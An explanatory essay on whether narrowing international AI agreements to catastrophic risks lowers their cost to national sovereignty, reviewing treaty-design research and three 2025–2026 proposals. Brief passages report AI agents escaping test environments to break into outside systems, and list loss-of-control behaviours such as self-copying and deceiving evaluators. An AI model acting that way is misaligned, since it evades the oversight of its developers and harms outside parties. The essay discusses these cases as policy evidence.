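# Limiting International AI Agreements to Catastrophic Risks to Reduce Their Cost to National Sovereignty

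## What is an AI agreement limited to catastrophic risks, and what is a sovereignty cost?

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of commitments that states make to one another about how they, and the companies and people under their laws, may build and use AI. Some of these agreements cover many subjects, including discrimination, privacy, elections and online content. A catastrophe-only agreement would cover only AI risks of mass casualties, comparable destruction or loss of human control. Each government would still decide for itself whether to let AI screen job applicants, mark school exams or filter the news.

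Supporters usually present this narrow scope as a way to bring in reluctant states. They argue that a narrower treaty takes away less of a state's sovereignty, which is its final authority over its own territory and people.

### Misuse, loss of control and frontier models

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as when a terrorist uses one to help design a new pathogen. Loss of control means that a highly autonomous system behaves in ways its operators cannot reliably predict or stop, even if nobody intends harm. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists both among four concerns that recur in national policies, along with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and mass persuasion. It describes loss of control as the most debated of the four and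 the hardest to define. Mass persuasion fits poorly in a narrow agreement, because a rule against it would come close to the rules on speech and content that such an agreement is supposed to leave out.

A treaty would address misuse and loss of control with different rules. A misuse rule requires states to stop terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors from using AI to cause mass harm. A loss-of-control rule restricts building or running AI systems that might escape human control, so it binds the state's own laboratories and agencies.

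Both instruments mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Developers train such a model by having computers process huge quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining a million billion operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

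A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies. According to the GCSP piece, South Korea's AI law and a Chinese standards framework both take roughly 10²⁶ FLOP as a reference point. Compute is attractive to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. But it is only a proxy for capability. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on training compute would not halt progress, even if it were set below current practice, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models.

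### The argument in three steps

The case for a catastrophe-only agreement, in its simplest form, runs like this:

1. States refuse AI agreements largely because of what these agreements take from their sovereignty.
2. Rules on ethics, rights and content account for much of that loss.
3. An agreement without such rules would therefore win states that refuse a broad one.

The 1919 fight in the United States over whether to join the League of Nations supports the first step but, if anything, counts against the second. Brookings' *The Sovereignty Wars* (2017) identifies national sovereignty as the core issue among the many at stake, meaning whether the country would keep its authority, its freedom of action and its power to shape its own future. The Senate never consented, and the United States stayed out. But the clause that the League's opponents attacked hardest was a security commitment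 to protect other members against aggression, and it had nothing to do with ethics or rights.

There is encouraging evidence that very different governments worry about the same dangers from AI. The GCSP piece cites frontier-risk frameworks from China and the United Arab Emirates, laws in Brazil and South Korea, and guidance from India and the European Union. But nearly all of these are domestic measures, which a government can rewrite on its own, so they don't show that governments would consent to be bound by others.

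There is also a gap between the second and third steps. Removing the rules on rights and content lowers the sovereignty cost of joining only if the remaining rules have a low sovereignty cost, or at least a lower one than the rules that were removed. Judging whether they do requires knowing what a sovereignty cost consists of.

### Where sovereignty costs come from

The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal gave an influential account of sovereignty costs in "Hard and Soft Law in International Governance" (2000). A passage from it, quoted in Hathaway's *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* (2008), places these costs on a scale. At the low end, a state gets a different outcome on some issue. Further up, it loses authority over decisions in a whole field. The most severe costs are "more fundamental encroachments on state sovereignty".

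Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, thinks the low end is too low because, read literally, it would count any event that changes an outcome as a sovereignty cost. She prefers a definition that several other scholars share, which is a reduction in the state's autonomy, or more exactly an intervention in its domestic structure of authority. Under that definition, an agreement that gives no power to an international body would be very unlikely to have a sovereignty cost.

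If Hathaway's definition is right, a sweeping text on AI ethics with no court, inspectorate or secretariat behind it has almost no sovereignty cost, so narrowing the text would reduce that cost very little. On Abbott and Snidal's scale, the same text would have a cost as soon as it changed what a government does. Governments tend to complain both about outside bodies and about limits on what they can do, so a broad definition is more useful for this debate. A sovereignty cost is the freedom of decision, control over its territory or final authority that a state gives up by joining an agreement.

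Such costs have at least four sources.

A **binding obligation** removes options from a state. A state that has ratified a cap on training compute cannot lawfully exceed it, even if its own scientists later conclude that the danger was smaller than they feared. Finke expects governments to revise their views faster on AI than in other policy fields, and so to want a credible way out before they sign.

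**Delegation** means that states hand decisions, inspection or interpretation to an international body. States often accept an obligation but resist delegation. The Genocide Convention of 1948, for example, has a clause that sends disputes to the International Court of Justice, and Hathaway notes that many states ratified the convention but opted out of that clause. A compute cap could meet the same resistance. Finke considers requiring a council of experts to approve any increase in the cap, but notes that a government might weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council, or be less cautious, and would then see the council's decision as a limit on its sovereignty.

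One sovereignty cost is intrusion. Verification, or checking that other parties keep the rules, may bring foreign inspectors into a country. They might want to see data centres, chip inventories and records of training runs, some of which are commercial or state secrets. Inspections reduce a state's control over its territory, and this can matter a great deal to the state even when the inspectors have no power to decide anything.

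An agreement **interferes in how a state governs its citizens** when its terms set what the state's courts must offer, what its police may watch or what its people may read. This can happen without any foreign official entering the country.

An agreement limited to catastrophic risks removes most of the last cost but does not by itself reduce the other three. A serious limit on frontier training could well increase intrusion, because a government can hardly rely on a rival's own account of what happens inside its data centres.

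Some of this worry may be overdone. Hathaway's main reply to critics of international law is that states consent to treaties and can usually revoke the authority they grant, so delegation is itself a way of exercising sovereignty. The reply has force, but she acknowledges its limits. The people who consent may not be those who normally make the law. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate can approve a treaty without a vote in the House of Representatives. Preferences change after ratification, a body may stretch its powers beyond the original grant, and a weak state may "consent" because a strong one leaves it little choice. Withdrawal can also be contentious. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate. Governments that consent to a treaty still bear a sovereignty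 cost, even if they judged the treaty worth it.

### A broad agreement: the Council of Europe convention

The clearest existing example of a broad AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council of Europe is a 46-member organisation for human rights and democracy that is separate from the European Union. The treaty aims to make activities throughout the life of an AI system fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

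The duties that follow concern central matters of domestic government. Each party must take measures to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, the separation of powers or the independence of judges, and must seek to protect people's ability to form opinions freely. It must protect privacy and equality, including gender equality. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must have enough information to contest decisions made using it, and a way to complain to the authorities. In the preamble, the parties oppose the use of AI for repression, such as arbitrary surveillance and censorship.

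Supervision of these duties is light. A conference of the parties meets, discusses and makes recommendations. Each state reports on what it has done within two years of joining and periodically after that. Each also sets up or designates its own oversight body, which must be independent and impartial, but the treaty does not provide for foreign inspectors. In the treaty's explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) stresses that governments have wide latitude. They may "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing law can be enough, and the drafters did not intend to create any new human rights obligations.

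So the convention's sovereignty cost is almost entirely of the fourth sort, and it varies enormously between states. A democracy with working courts and a data protection law might join and change little, but a government that relies on censorship and mass surveillance would have to change how it rules. For such a government, the second step of the argument looks right: the content of the rules is the obstacle, and removing those rules would remove most of the objection.

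The convention does not cover national defence or, with limited exceptions, research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use. Frontier models are trained at that stage, so a limit meant to prevent loss of control would apply to work that the convention, despite its broader scope, mostly exempts. This is one reason to doubt that a narrower agreement is always less demanding.

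### Scope, depth and participation

Scholars of international relations spent years arguing over whether international institutions matter. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal wanted to supplement that debate with a close look at how such institutions work. People discussing AI treaties can easily confuse three features of institutional design.

Scope is the range of subjects an agreement covers. Depth is how differently a state acts because of the agreement. Participation refers to which states join, and whether they include those whose conduct matters most.

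An agreement's scope and depth can vary independently. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 is very broad, with articles on torture, education, marriage, work and leisure. Yet it is not legally binding, and Hathaway observes that it grants no authority to any international organisation, so a government could vote for it without changing its conduct. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is far narrower. Its central rule is that states without nuclear weapons must not acquire them. To back that rule, those states accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Finke describes as a degree of international control unprecedented for a voluntary agreement.

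Finke thinks governments accepted it because they believed strongly in the danger. A state convinced that nuclear war might destroy it will put up with inspectors it would otherwise turn away. Likewise, he argues, the more firmly governments believe in large-scale AI risk, the less weight they will give to preserving sovereignty. If he is right, whether governments accept a deep agreement could depend more on their belief in the danger than on how many subjects the agreement leaves out. For his own example, he makes the large assumption that governments would come to see AI much as they saw nuclear war in the 1960s.

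It matters which states join an agreement, as well as how many. Eleven non-European states, including the United States, Japan and Canada, joined the Council of Europe's negotiations, which were open to outsiders that shared the organisation's values and aims. China was not among them. Its absence might be tolerable for a treaty on, say, bias in hiring software, since each member's citizens gain from the rules at home whatever happens elsewhere. But an agreement on frontier training that lacked either the United States or China would leave much of the danger in place. Finke puts the United States ahead, with Chinese models about seven months behind. His scenario therefore starts with the NATO members and China, and he expects them to press the remaining states to sign.

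## Who proposes such agreements, and what would they contain?

Finke's cap on training compute is a scholar's scenario, and most of what think tanks, company heads and campaigners have asked of governments since 2025 is milder. An Indian think tank has proposed a compact on extreme risks, and the head of the AI company Anthropic has taken a short list of requests to the UN Security Council. Both proposals are close to a catastrophe-only agreement. A large group of public figures has also petitioned for "red lines", in a petition that covers a good deal more than such an agreement would.

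### The Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks

Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, launched its 90-page report *The Essential Convergence* in Geneva on 6 July 2026. The group wants states to agree on definitions, minimum safeguards and joint responses for the most severe AI risks, and to keep their own laws for everything else. The GCSP opinion piece on rival powers' shared fears is about this report, so the two are not separate evidence.

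The compact covers the four risks that the GCSP piece lists: cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. ICT4Peace, a foundation that co-hosted the launch, adds that commanders could have less time to decide if armed forces build AI into nuclear early-warning systems. It also says that non-experts can already use advanced models to write laboratory protocols that approach expert quality, and that a system beyond human control might copy itself, acquire resources, deceive its evaluators or improve itself without supervision.

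The safeguards would apply to frontier models. The GCSP piece gives a reference band of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, paired with capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. The band is so wide that the cluster of ten thousand chips that needed 116 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷. Read literally, the capability test also has a gap, because once several companies have matched a dangerous model, another model of the same strength is no longer beyond the state of the art. The group does want governments to review the band as algorithms improve.

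Developers would test these models for the four dangers before release and then report serious incidents within about 72 hours. These could include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), an autonomous cyberattack that causes harm, the failure of a biological safeguard or a significant loss of control. Sundeep Waslekar, the group's president and the report's main author, insists that these tools should serve only to prevent the four risks and not grow into centralised global regulation.

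It is less clear that there are four such risks. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* lists two targets for minimum safeguards: AI that enables weapons of mass destruction, and irreversible loss of human control. That list would exclude manipulation and most cyberattacks. A government worried about its sovereignty would want to know which list an agreement used before signing it.

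Testing before release also does little about accidents inside the laboratory. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* recounts. A reporting rule might have alerted other governments quickly, but it would not have prevented the break-in.

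The compact would have no central authority, so states would delegate little power. It would rely largely on what the group calls demand-side governance. Rules aimed at developers depend on the few states where developers work, but models spread to other countries through open downloads and online access. Importing countries could therefore set their own conditions for any AI system in their markets, such as certification, insurance or rules on what public bodies may buy. The panel at the launch also discussed using minerals as leverage. These measures could work even if the United States or China stayed out, provided that developers valued those markets enough to comply. They would not cover a model that a company or an army trains and uses in its own country.

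### Do similar national rules show that states would sign?

The title of the GCSP report refers to its main factual claim, that countries as different as the United States, China, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates are already adopting complementary rules on the worst risks. The report's examples support a weaker claim.

South Korea's AI act and the European Union's are binding law. The Great American AI Act, which the GCSP piece cites for its compute threshold, is a discussion draft by two members of Congress. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and it rejects mandatory licensing. The 72-hour window comes from New York's RAISE Act, and American states cannot make treaties. The Emirati example is the policy of a technology company, G42, and one of the Chinese examples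 comes from a research laboratory in Shanghai. The GCSP piece reports that Brazil has passed a law, but according to the Strategic Foresight Group's own summary, Brazil is still developing one.

A country that tests AI models before release protects its own people whether or not other countries test theirs, so it has good reason to require testing even without a treaty. It has much less reason to stop dangerous training alone, because a rival may carry on and overtake it. The rules countries have adopted domestically so far mostly cover testing and reporting, the measures that least need a treaty.

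A government can favour testing at home and reject control from abroad, as the United States does. Three months after ordering the testing scheme, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI (*AI leaders to brief UN*, The Straits Times).

Supporters can reasonably reply that shared perceptions of a threat may be enough for cooperation, even between strategic rivals, as Greminger (2026) argues in *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks*. Greminger, who directs the GCSP, calls the compact "a rather light form of regulation" and points out that states with very different outlooks have recently agreed on a UN convention against cybercrime and on an ocean treaty. The cybercrime convention is the closer precedent, but it is aimed at criminals. It suggests that rivals might accept a rule against misuse, but it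 is little evidence that they would accept limits on their own laboratories. And if the compact required only what states already do at home, it would be easy to join because it would change so little.

The GCSP piece contains better evidence, a promise from one government to another. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol, also aimed at misuse, to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

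### Amodei's requests to the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, briefed the Security Council by video at a meeting that France had convened. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, reports that he named two main risks, misuse and loss of control, and called both serious enough for the Council rather than only for economic or technology ministries. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out his three requests:

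1. Narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
2. Evaluation and verification systems, so that states can assess what frontier models can do and check that others keep their commitments.
3. Common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss-of-control risks, together with a system for notifying states of AI incidents that matter to global security.

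The only prohibition he named concerns misuse. He asked for tests and notifications to address loss of control, but these would not by themselves stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

A ban on AI-made biological weapons could probably win very wide support, partly because most states have already accepted its substance. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop such weapons by any means. A new agreement might also require governments to make AI companies block this kind of use. The convention has no inspectorate, but Trump has proposed an American-led effort to enforce it with AI-assisted verification. The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* examines the passage of his speech to the General Assembly in which he did so. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw a real opportunity in this proposal from an administration otherwise sceptical of multilateral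 bodies, but thought the first task was to turn a brief comment into a dialogue.

Verification matters here because the offenders may include states as well as terrorists, and a state with a secret weapons programme can sign a ban and continue the programme. About two weeks before the Council met, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models.

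Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it sells frontier models and its rivals would have to follow the same rules. By its own account, it already tests every model for dangerous capabilities and publishes its risk reports, so a common standard would add less to its costs than to those of a company that tests little. It has also lobbied for such rules at home. The Free Press Journal's *Biological Risks May Soon Follow* describes Anthropic's call for binding regulation of frontier AI, with mandatory safety testing and government oversight before wide deployment.

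Verification would also be useful to Anthropic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's view that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. Otherwise, a company that slows down lets its competitors take the lead. But some of Amodei's requests would be awkward for Anthropic. The company reported four cases in the summer of 2026 in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during tests, and a notification rule could make such voluntary disclosures mandatory.

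At the same meeting, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards and rapid incident reporting, much as Amodei did. Other speakers differed on which risks to address. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, listed concentration of power alongside misuse and loss of control. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company built around openly shared models, thought the biggest danger was the gap between those who have powerful AI and those who don't, and he wanted more open-source tools. A treaty on concentration of power would soon affect competition law and industrial policy, which a catastrophe-only agreement is meant to leave to each state.

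### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a petition from September 2025, urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. Three nonprofit groups organised it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. More than 200 people signed, including former heads of state, Nobel laureates and employees of leading AI companies.

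The letter calling for AI red lines does not specify what they should be. According to the Wikipedia article *Global call for AI red lines*, it warns of engineered pandemics, disinformation, large-scale manipulation, unemployment and loss of control. Press accounts give some examples of possible prohibitions. The Verge mentions AI that impersonates a human or replicates itself. A news summary, *Global Call for Binding AI Red Lines by 2026*, adds lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and direct AI control of nuclear arsenals.

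Bans on self-replication and on AI control of nuclear arsenals would fit in a catastrophe-only agreement. Autonomous weapons are a military question, while surveillance and impersonation are questions of rights and content. Governments that depend on mass surveillance would resist a ban on it as they would the Council of Europe's convention. The petition's standard might also exclude mass surveillance, because the signatories want to prevent "universally unacceptable risks" and the governments that carry it out plainly accept it.

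Governments look very likely to miss the deadline. By early October 2026 they had reached no such agreement. In late September Bengio, who had signed the petition, was still asking the Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident, a far more basic step than an enforceable ban. The United States was opposing any new global governance structure. Diplomats could still produce a political declaration by December, but working enforcement by then is hard to imagine.

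### Who would check?

Verification is the least developed part of all three proposals. The compact relies on national authorities and importing countries, and Amodei asked for verification systems that nobody has built yet. Supporters of the red lines want an independent body to implement them.

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, issued by scientists at IDAIS, would require developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross a red line, for example through rigorous testing or mathematical proof. A government could adopt that rule without admitting foreign inspectors, although other states would then have to trust its judgement of the evidence. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, goes much further. One of its protocols would forbid the development of AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity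 until adequate safety measures exist. The proposal also suggests a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to monitor compliance, a joint laboratory and a mechanism for settling disputes. Although its subject is narrow, states would have to delegate a lot of authority, as they would under the draft treaty of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants strict limits on frontier training.

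| Proposal | Risks covered | Duties | Who checks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Foresight Group's compact (July 2026) | Cyber escalation; biological and chemical weapons; mass manipulation; loss of control | Test frontier models before release; report serious incidents within about 72 hours | National authorities; importing countries, through market conditions | AI rules unrelated to the four risks; a central regulator |
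| Amodei's requests (September 2026) | Misuse, above all for biological weapons; loss of control | Ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons; apply common tests; notify other states of grave incidents | States, through verification systems that they have yet to design | Rules on rights and content; a fixed limit on training |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (September 2025) | Pandemics; disinformation; manipulation; unemployment; loss of control | Obey prohibitions that governments have yet to choose | An independent body, in its supporters' plans | A definite list of red lines |

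## Why would a narrower agreement win more states?

Supporters of a catastrophe-only agreement expect governments that refuse a broad AI treaty to sign a shorter one. Whether they would sign depends on which clauses they objected to.

Think of a treaty as a bundle of clauses. A government estimates what it would gain or lose from each clause, adds up the results and subtracts a fixed cost of joining. It joins if the total is positive:

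g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ − F > 0

Each g is the state's net gain from one clause, after subtracting any loss of sovereignty it causes. F is the fixed cost, which the state bears whatever the treaty contains. It includes things like diplomats' time, a vote in the legislature and staff to write periodic reports.

### An example with three states

This example has three states: a leader in frontier AI, a rival close behind it, and a developing state that trains no frontier models. Negotiators have drafted three sets of provisions: rules against misuse; rules on ethics, rights and content ("content rules"); and limits on frontier training. The fixed cost is 2. All the numbers are invented, and for now a state's gains and losses do not depend on who else joins.

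| | Leading developer | Rival | Developing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse rules | +4 | +4 | +1 |
| Content rules | −6 | −5 | +3 |
| Training limits | −7 | −4 | 0 |
| Fixed cost | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| **Total with all three sets of clauses** | −11 | −7 | +2 |
| **Total with misuse rules only** | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| **Total with misuse rules and training limits** | −5 | −2 | −1 |

The leading AI state and its rival both fear terrorists with powerful AI, and both dislike outside rules on what their citizens may say or how their police may watch them. The leading state has the most to lose from a limit on training. The developing state buys its AI from abroad, so it would give up nothing under a training limit, and it likes content rules that would restrain foreign companies.

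With all three sets of clauses in the treaty, only the developing state joins. With misuse rules alone, the leader and the rival join, but the developing state drops out because a gain of 1 does not cover the fixed cost. (A clause that gave it some benefit could bring it back.)

In this example, a treaty with misuse rules and training limits attracts no states, although both concern catastrophe. Removing the content rules from the full treaty would lose its only member. Removing ethics clauses helps only if they were what kept a state out, and either the content rules or the training limits would be enough to keep the leader out. The leader would accept misuse rules and training limits together only if its loss from the limits fell from 7 to less than 2.

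Negotiators could also move the content rules into a separate treaty. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the environmental economist Barrett (2008) recommended a similar approach to climate change, with separate but linked agreements on individual gases. In the example, the developing state would join a separate content treaty (3 − 2 = +1), the two AI powers would join the misuse treaty, and no state would join a treaty on training limits.

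A state's gains often depend on who else joins, especially for training limits. Suppose each AI power would gain 6 if the other limited its training. If both joined a treaty with misuse rules and training limits, the leader would get −5 + 6 = +1 and the rival −2 + 6 = +4, so both would be better off than with no treaty. But if the rival joined first, the leader could stay out and still gain the 6. A clause that brings the treaty into force only when both have ratified it would remove that option. The leader would still be tempted to sign and then cheat, because it would avoid the 7 it loses by limiting its own training.

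### Treaties that require little

Cheating on treaties seems to be less common than this temptation would suggest. Lawyers and political scientists including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young found that states generally keep their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted the finding but doubted that it would hold for more ambitious treaties. States choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend much time negotiating one they expect to break. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less after budget cuts yet plays no more wrong notes, because it has switched to easier pieces.

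Counting treaty violations is not very informative unless one knows how demanding the treaty was. Downs and colleagues measure this by depth, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

In one example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and consider cutting them by equal amounts. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from keeping the deal. The punishment for cheating is a return to high tariffs. Two periods of punishment are enough to protect a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. That limit depends on the assumed payoffs and interest rate, but the general result is that deeper agreements need heavier punishments.

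Trade policy fits this pattern. When governments opened their markets much further in the Uruguay Round of trade talks, they also gave the new World Trade Organization stronger enforcement. Under GATT, the earlier trade agreement, either party to a dispute could block a panel's report. Under the new rules, members adopt the report automatically unless all of them reject it. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals had weak enforcement and, on this view, little depth, since most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification. The SALT II arms treaty even allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent.

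Downs and colleagues concede that their argument would fail if governments were seldom tempted to cheat, and that outsiders can hardly observe how tempted a government is. They also found a few deep arms agreements without enforcement provisions, though these date from the years of the Soviet collapse.

An AI misuse treaty could look successful for the same reason as the orchestra. Most governments already forbid their citizens to make biological weapons and would continue to do so without a new treaty, so a long list of compliant members would be weak evidence that the treaty had made anyone safer. The same problem affects the +4 in the example, because the leader's gain from misuse rules has to come mainly from other states policing their territory better than they otherwise would. If they change nothing, the gain is close to zero and no longer covers the fixed cost, unless a government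 values signing for some other reason, such as credit with its voters.

### Many modest members or a few ambitious ones

Much of the research on participation concerns environmental treaties, and environmental economists usually call an agreement narrow when it has few members, whereas in the AI debate the word means that an agreement covers few subjects. The Montreal Protocol was narrow only in its subject matter. NYU CIC's *What Makes International Agreements Work* describes the protocol's focus on ozone-depleting CFCs as narrow, but the protocol started with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 per cent of world CFC consumption.

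Barrett predicted in 1994 that environmental agreements would have either many signatories promising very little or a few promising a lot. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* says climate negotiators have confirmed this "with depressing regularity". But Barrett's "Consensus Treaties" (2002) slightly weakened the usual assumption about how rationally states behave, and found that countries would then often do better with a treaty that all of them join, even if full membership limits how much each one has to do.

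Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, uses a simple model to compare the two main climate treaties. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 imposed binding cuts on only 37 countries. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has 195 signatories, but each sets its own pledge, which is not legally binding. Days after the Paris talks ended, Barrett (2015), in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, asked whether countries had reached consensus only because the agreement requires very little of them.

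In the model, w is the weight that members give to one another's welfare when they settle their commitments. It lies between 0 and 1, and a low w means modest commitments. With m members, each one contributes

w(m − 1)c/b

where c is the benefit that each other member gets from a unit of effort, and b measures how steeply the cost of effort rises. A country prefers membership to free riding only if m is no greater than 1 + 2/w.

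At most three countries take part when w = 1, and at most 21 when w = 0.1. Each of the 21 gives little weight to the others, but its effort helps 20 partners instead of two. It therefore contributes exactly as much as a member of the three-country treaty, and total effort is seven times as great.

All of that improvement comes from the additional members. Harstad therefore finds that modest commitments work better only when there are many countries worth attracting and few of them would join an ambitious treaty. The first condition fits misuse fairly well, since terrorists could run a stolen or openly shared model almost anywhere, but it fits frontier training badly. If only two countries matter, both join at w = 1 under the formula, and lowering w to 0.1 would cut their effort by nine-tenths without adding a member. The model assumes identical countries and a problem like pollution, so it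 is a rough guide at best for AI. But it suggests that a shallow agreement makes more sense against misuse than against loss of control.

### When reluctant members need not weaken the rules

It seems natural that adding a reluctant state to a treaty would dilute the rules for everyone. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that this conclusion depends on an assumption that people often leave unspoken, which is that all members must adopt the same policy. (By "broader" he means having more members.)

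Suppose three countries share a polluted lake, and only two are keen to clean it up. If all three must meet the same limit, the keen countries have to loosen it until the third will accept. If each can have its own limit, the keen countries have no reason to loosen theirs, because the reluctant country wants to keep its own pollution high but gains nothing from extra pollution by its neighbours.

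Gilligan also works through an example with five states. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. One of the four proposes the terms. If all five take part, the fifth state cuts its pollution only to 1.34, but the total falls to about 2.2. If the other four make a treaty without it, the total falls only to about 3.5. The three members that didn't propose the terms pollute more in the smaller treaty, 0.33 units each instead of 0.11, because they get less in return for their cuts.

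The example itself relies on the strong assumption that if any invited state refuses, there is no treaty in that round and bargaining continues. The fifth state would prefer to let the other four clean up without it, but the unanimity rule removes that option.

Treaties differ in how much uniformity they need. Countries that share the euro have a single money supply, and before they adopted it there was much discussion of letting a "hard core" of countries go first. GATT allowed its members to keep different tariffs, and its founders invited a wide range of states and admitted India, then one of the most protectionist countries in the world.

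A ban on using AI to make biological weapons is a uniform policy, since the permitted amount is zero for every country. That uniformity doesn't prevent agreement as long as nearly all governments want the amount to be zero. A single compute threshold for all countries is also uniform, but negotiators could instead give each country its own ceiling. In the three-state example, a ceiling loose enough to subtract only 1 from the leader's total would leave it at +1, so it would join.

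But the comparison with pollution fails here, because AI powers care a great deal about who is ahead, whereas the countries around the lake care how dirty the water is, not who pollutes most. A higher ceiling for the leader would preserve the gap its rival wants to close, while a higher ceiling for the rival would help close it. Separate bilateral deals could also fit each state's circumstances, but Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that negotiating many of them multiplies transaction costs.

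### What 200 environmental treaties show

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), tested the trade-off on more than 200 global environmental treaties. They doubted that depth was a single quantity, so they examined how each of several treaty features was related to the number of countries that ratified. An earlier version, *On commitment levels and compliance mechanisms*, gives the period as 1950 to 2006.

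They expected precise obligations to deter governments, because breaches are easier to spot and states have a harder time adapting to surprises. They expected monitoring and enforcement to deter governments too, since governments tend to see both as threats to their sovereignty. But they expected financial or technical help and procedures for settling disputes to attract members.

| Feature of the treaty | Expected effect on ratifications | Effect found |
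|---|---|---|
| Specific obligations | Fewer | Fewer |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Fewer | No significant effect |
| Assistance | More | More, by a substantial margin |
| Dispute settlement | More | More |

The result for monitoring and enforcement counts against the view that governments stay away mainly because of outside checks. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators do not necessarily have to water down a treaty to get more members, which they call "moderately good news". Their caution is justified because the study covers only treaties that governments managed to negotiate. It omits any monitoring schemes that were so unwelcome that talks collapsed.

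A later study of environmental treaties, Spilker and Koubi's *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, found that strong obligations, monitoring, enforcement and dispute settlement made ratification less likely, while technical assistance made it more likely. The two studies agree about obligations and assistance but not about outside checks. Some governments have accepted monitoring of their pollution, but given this disagreement, it would be unwise to assume that governments will also accept inspectors in their data centres.

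The 2013 study has two other limitations when applied to AI. It counts ratifications, so a small island state adds as much to the result as the United States or China. The features in the table also cover how precise treaties are and what machinery they have, but not their scope, so the study doesn't show whether a treaty on one subject attracts more states than a treaty on five.

The finding on specific obligations suggests that softening an agreement's commitments, without narrowing its subject, could also make it easier to join. Bernauer and colleagues cite several studies in which more countries ratified treaties that had escape clauses or other flexible terms. Finke recommends letting states withdraw from a cap on training compute at four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he reasons that members could react before an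 outsider building one caught up. In the three-state example, an easy exit would reduce the leader's loss from training limits but make those limits less reliable for the rival.

### Is a thin agreement worth having?

A sceptic could still object that a thin agreement gains members only because it changes nothing. The best-known example is an environmental plan for the Mediterranean. Downs and colleagues write that governments reached consensus on it by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping and leaving out enforcement, and that pollution then increased.

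The usual reply is that even a thin agreement can get members into the habit of exchanging reports, help officials get to know their counterparts, and provide a forum for complaints before they become crises. Chayes and Chayes argued that transparency can deter cheating even without sanctions, because states expect to gain less from a violation they think others will discover. Dispute procedures can also separate real violations from misunderstandings, which would be valuable in AI because a laboratory accident might look like an attack.

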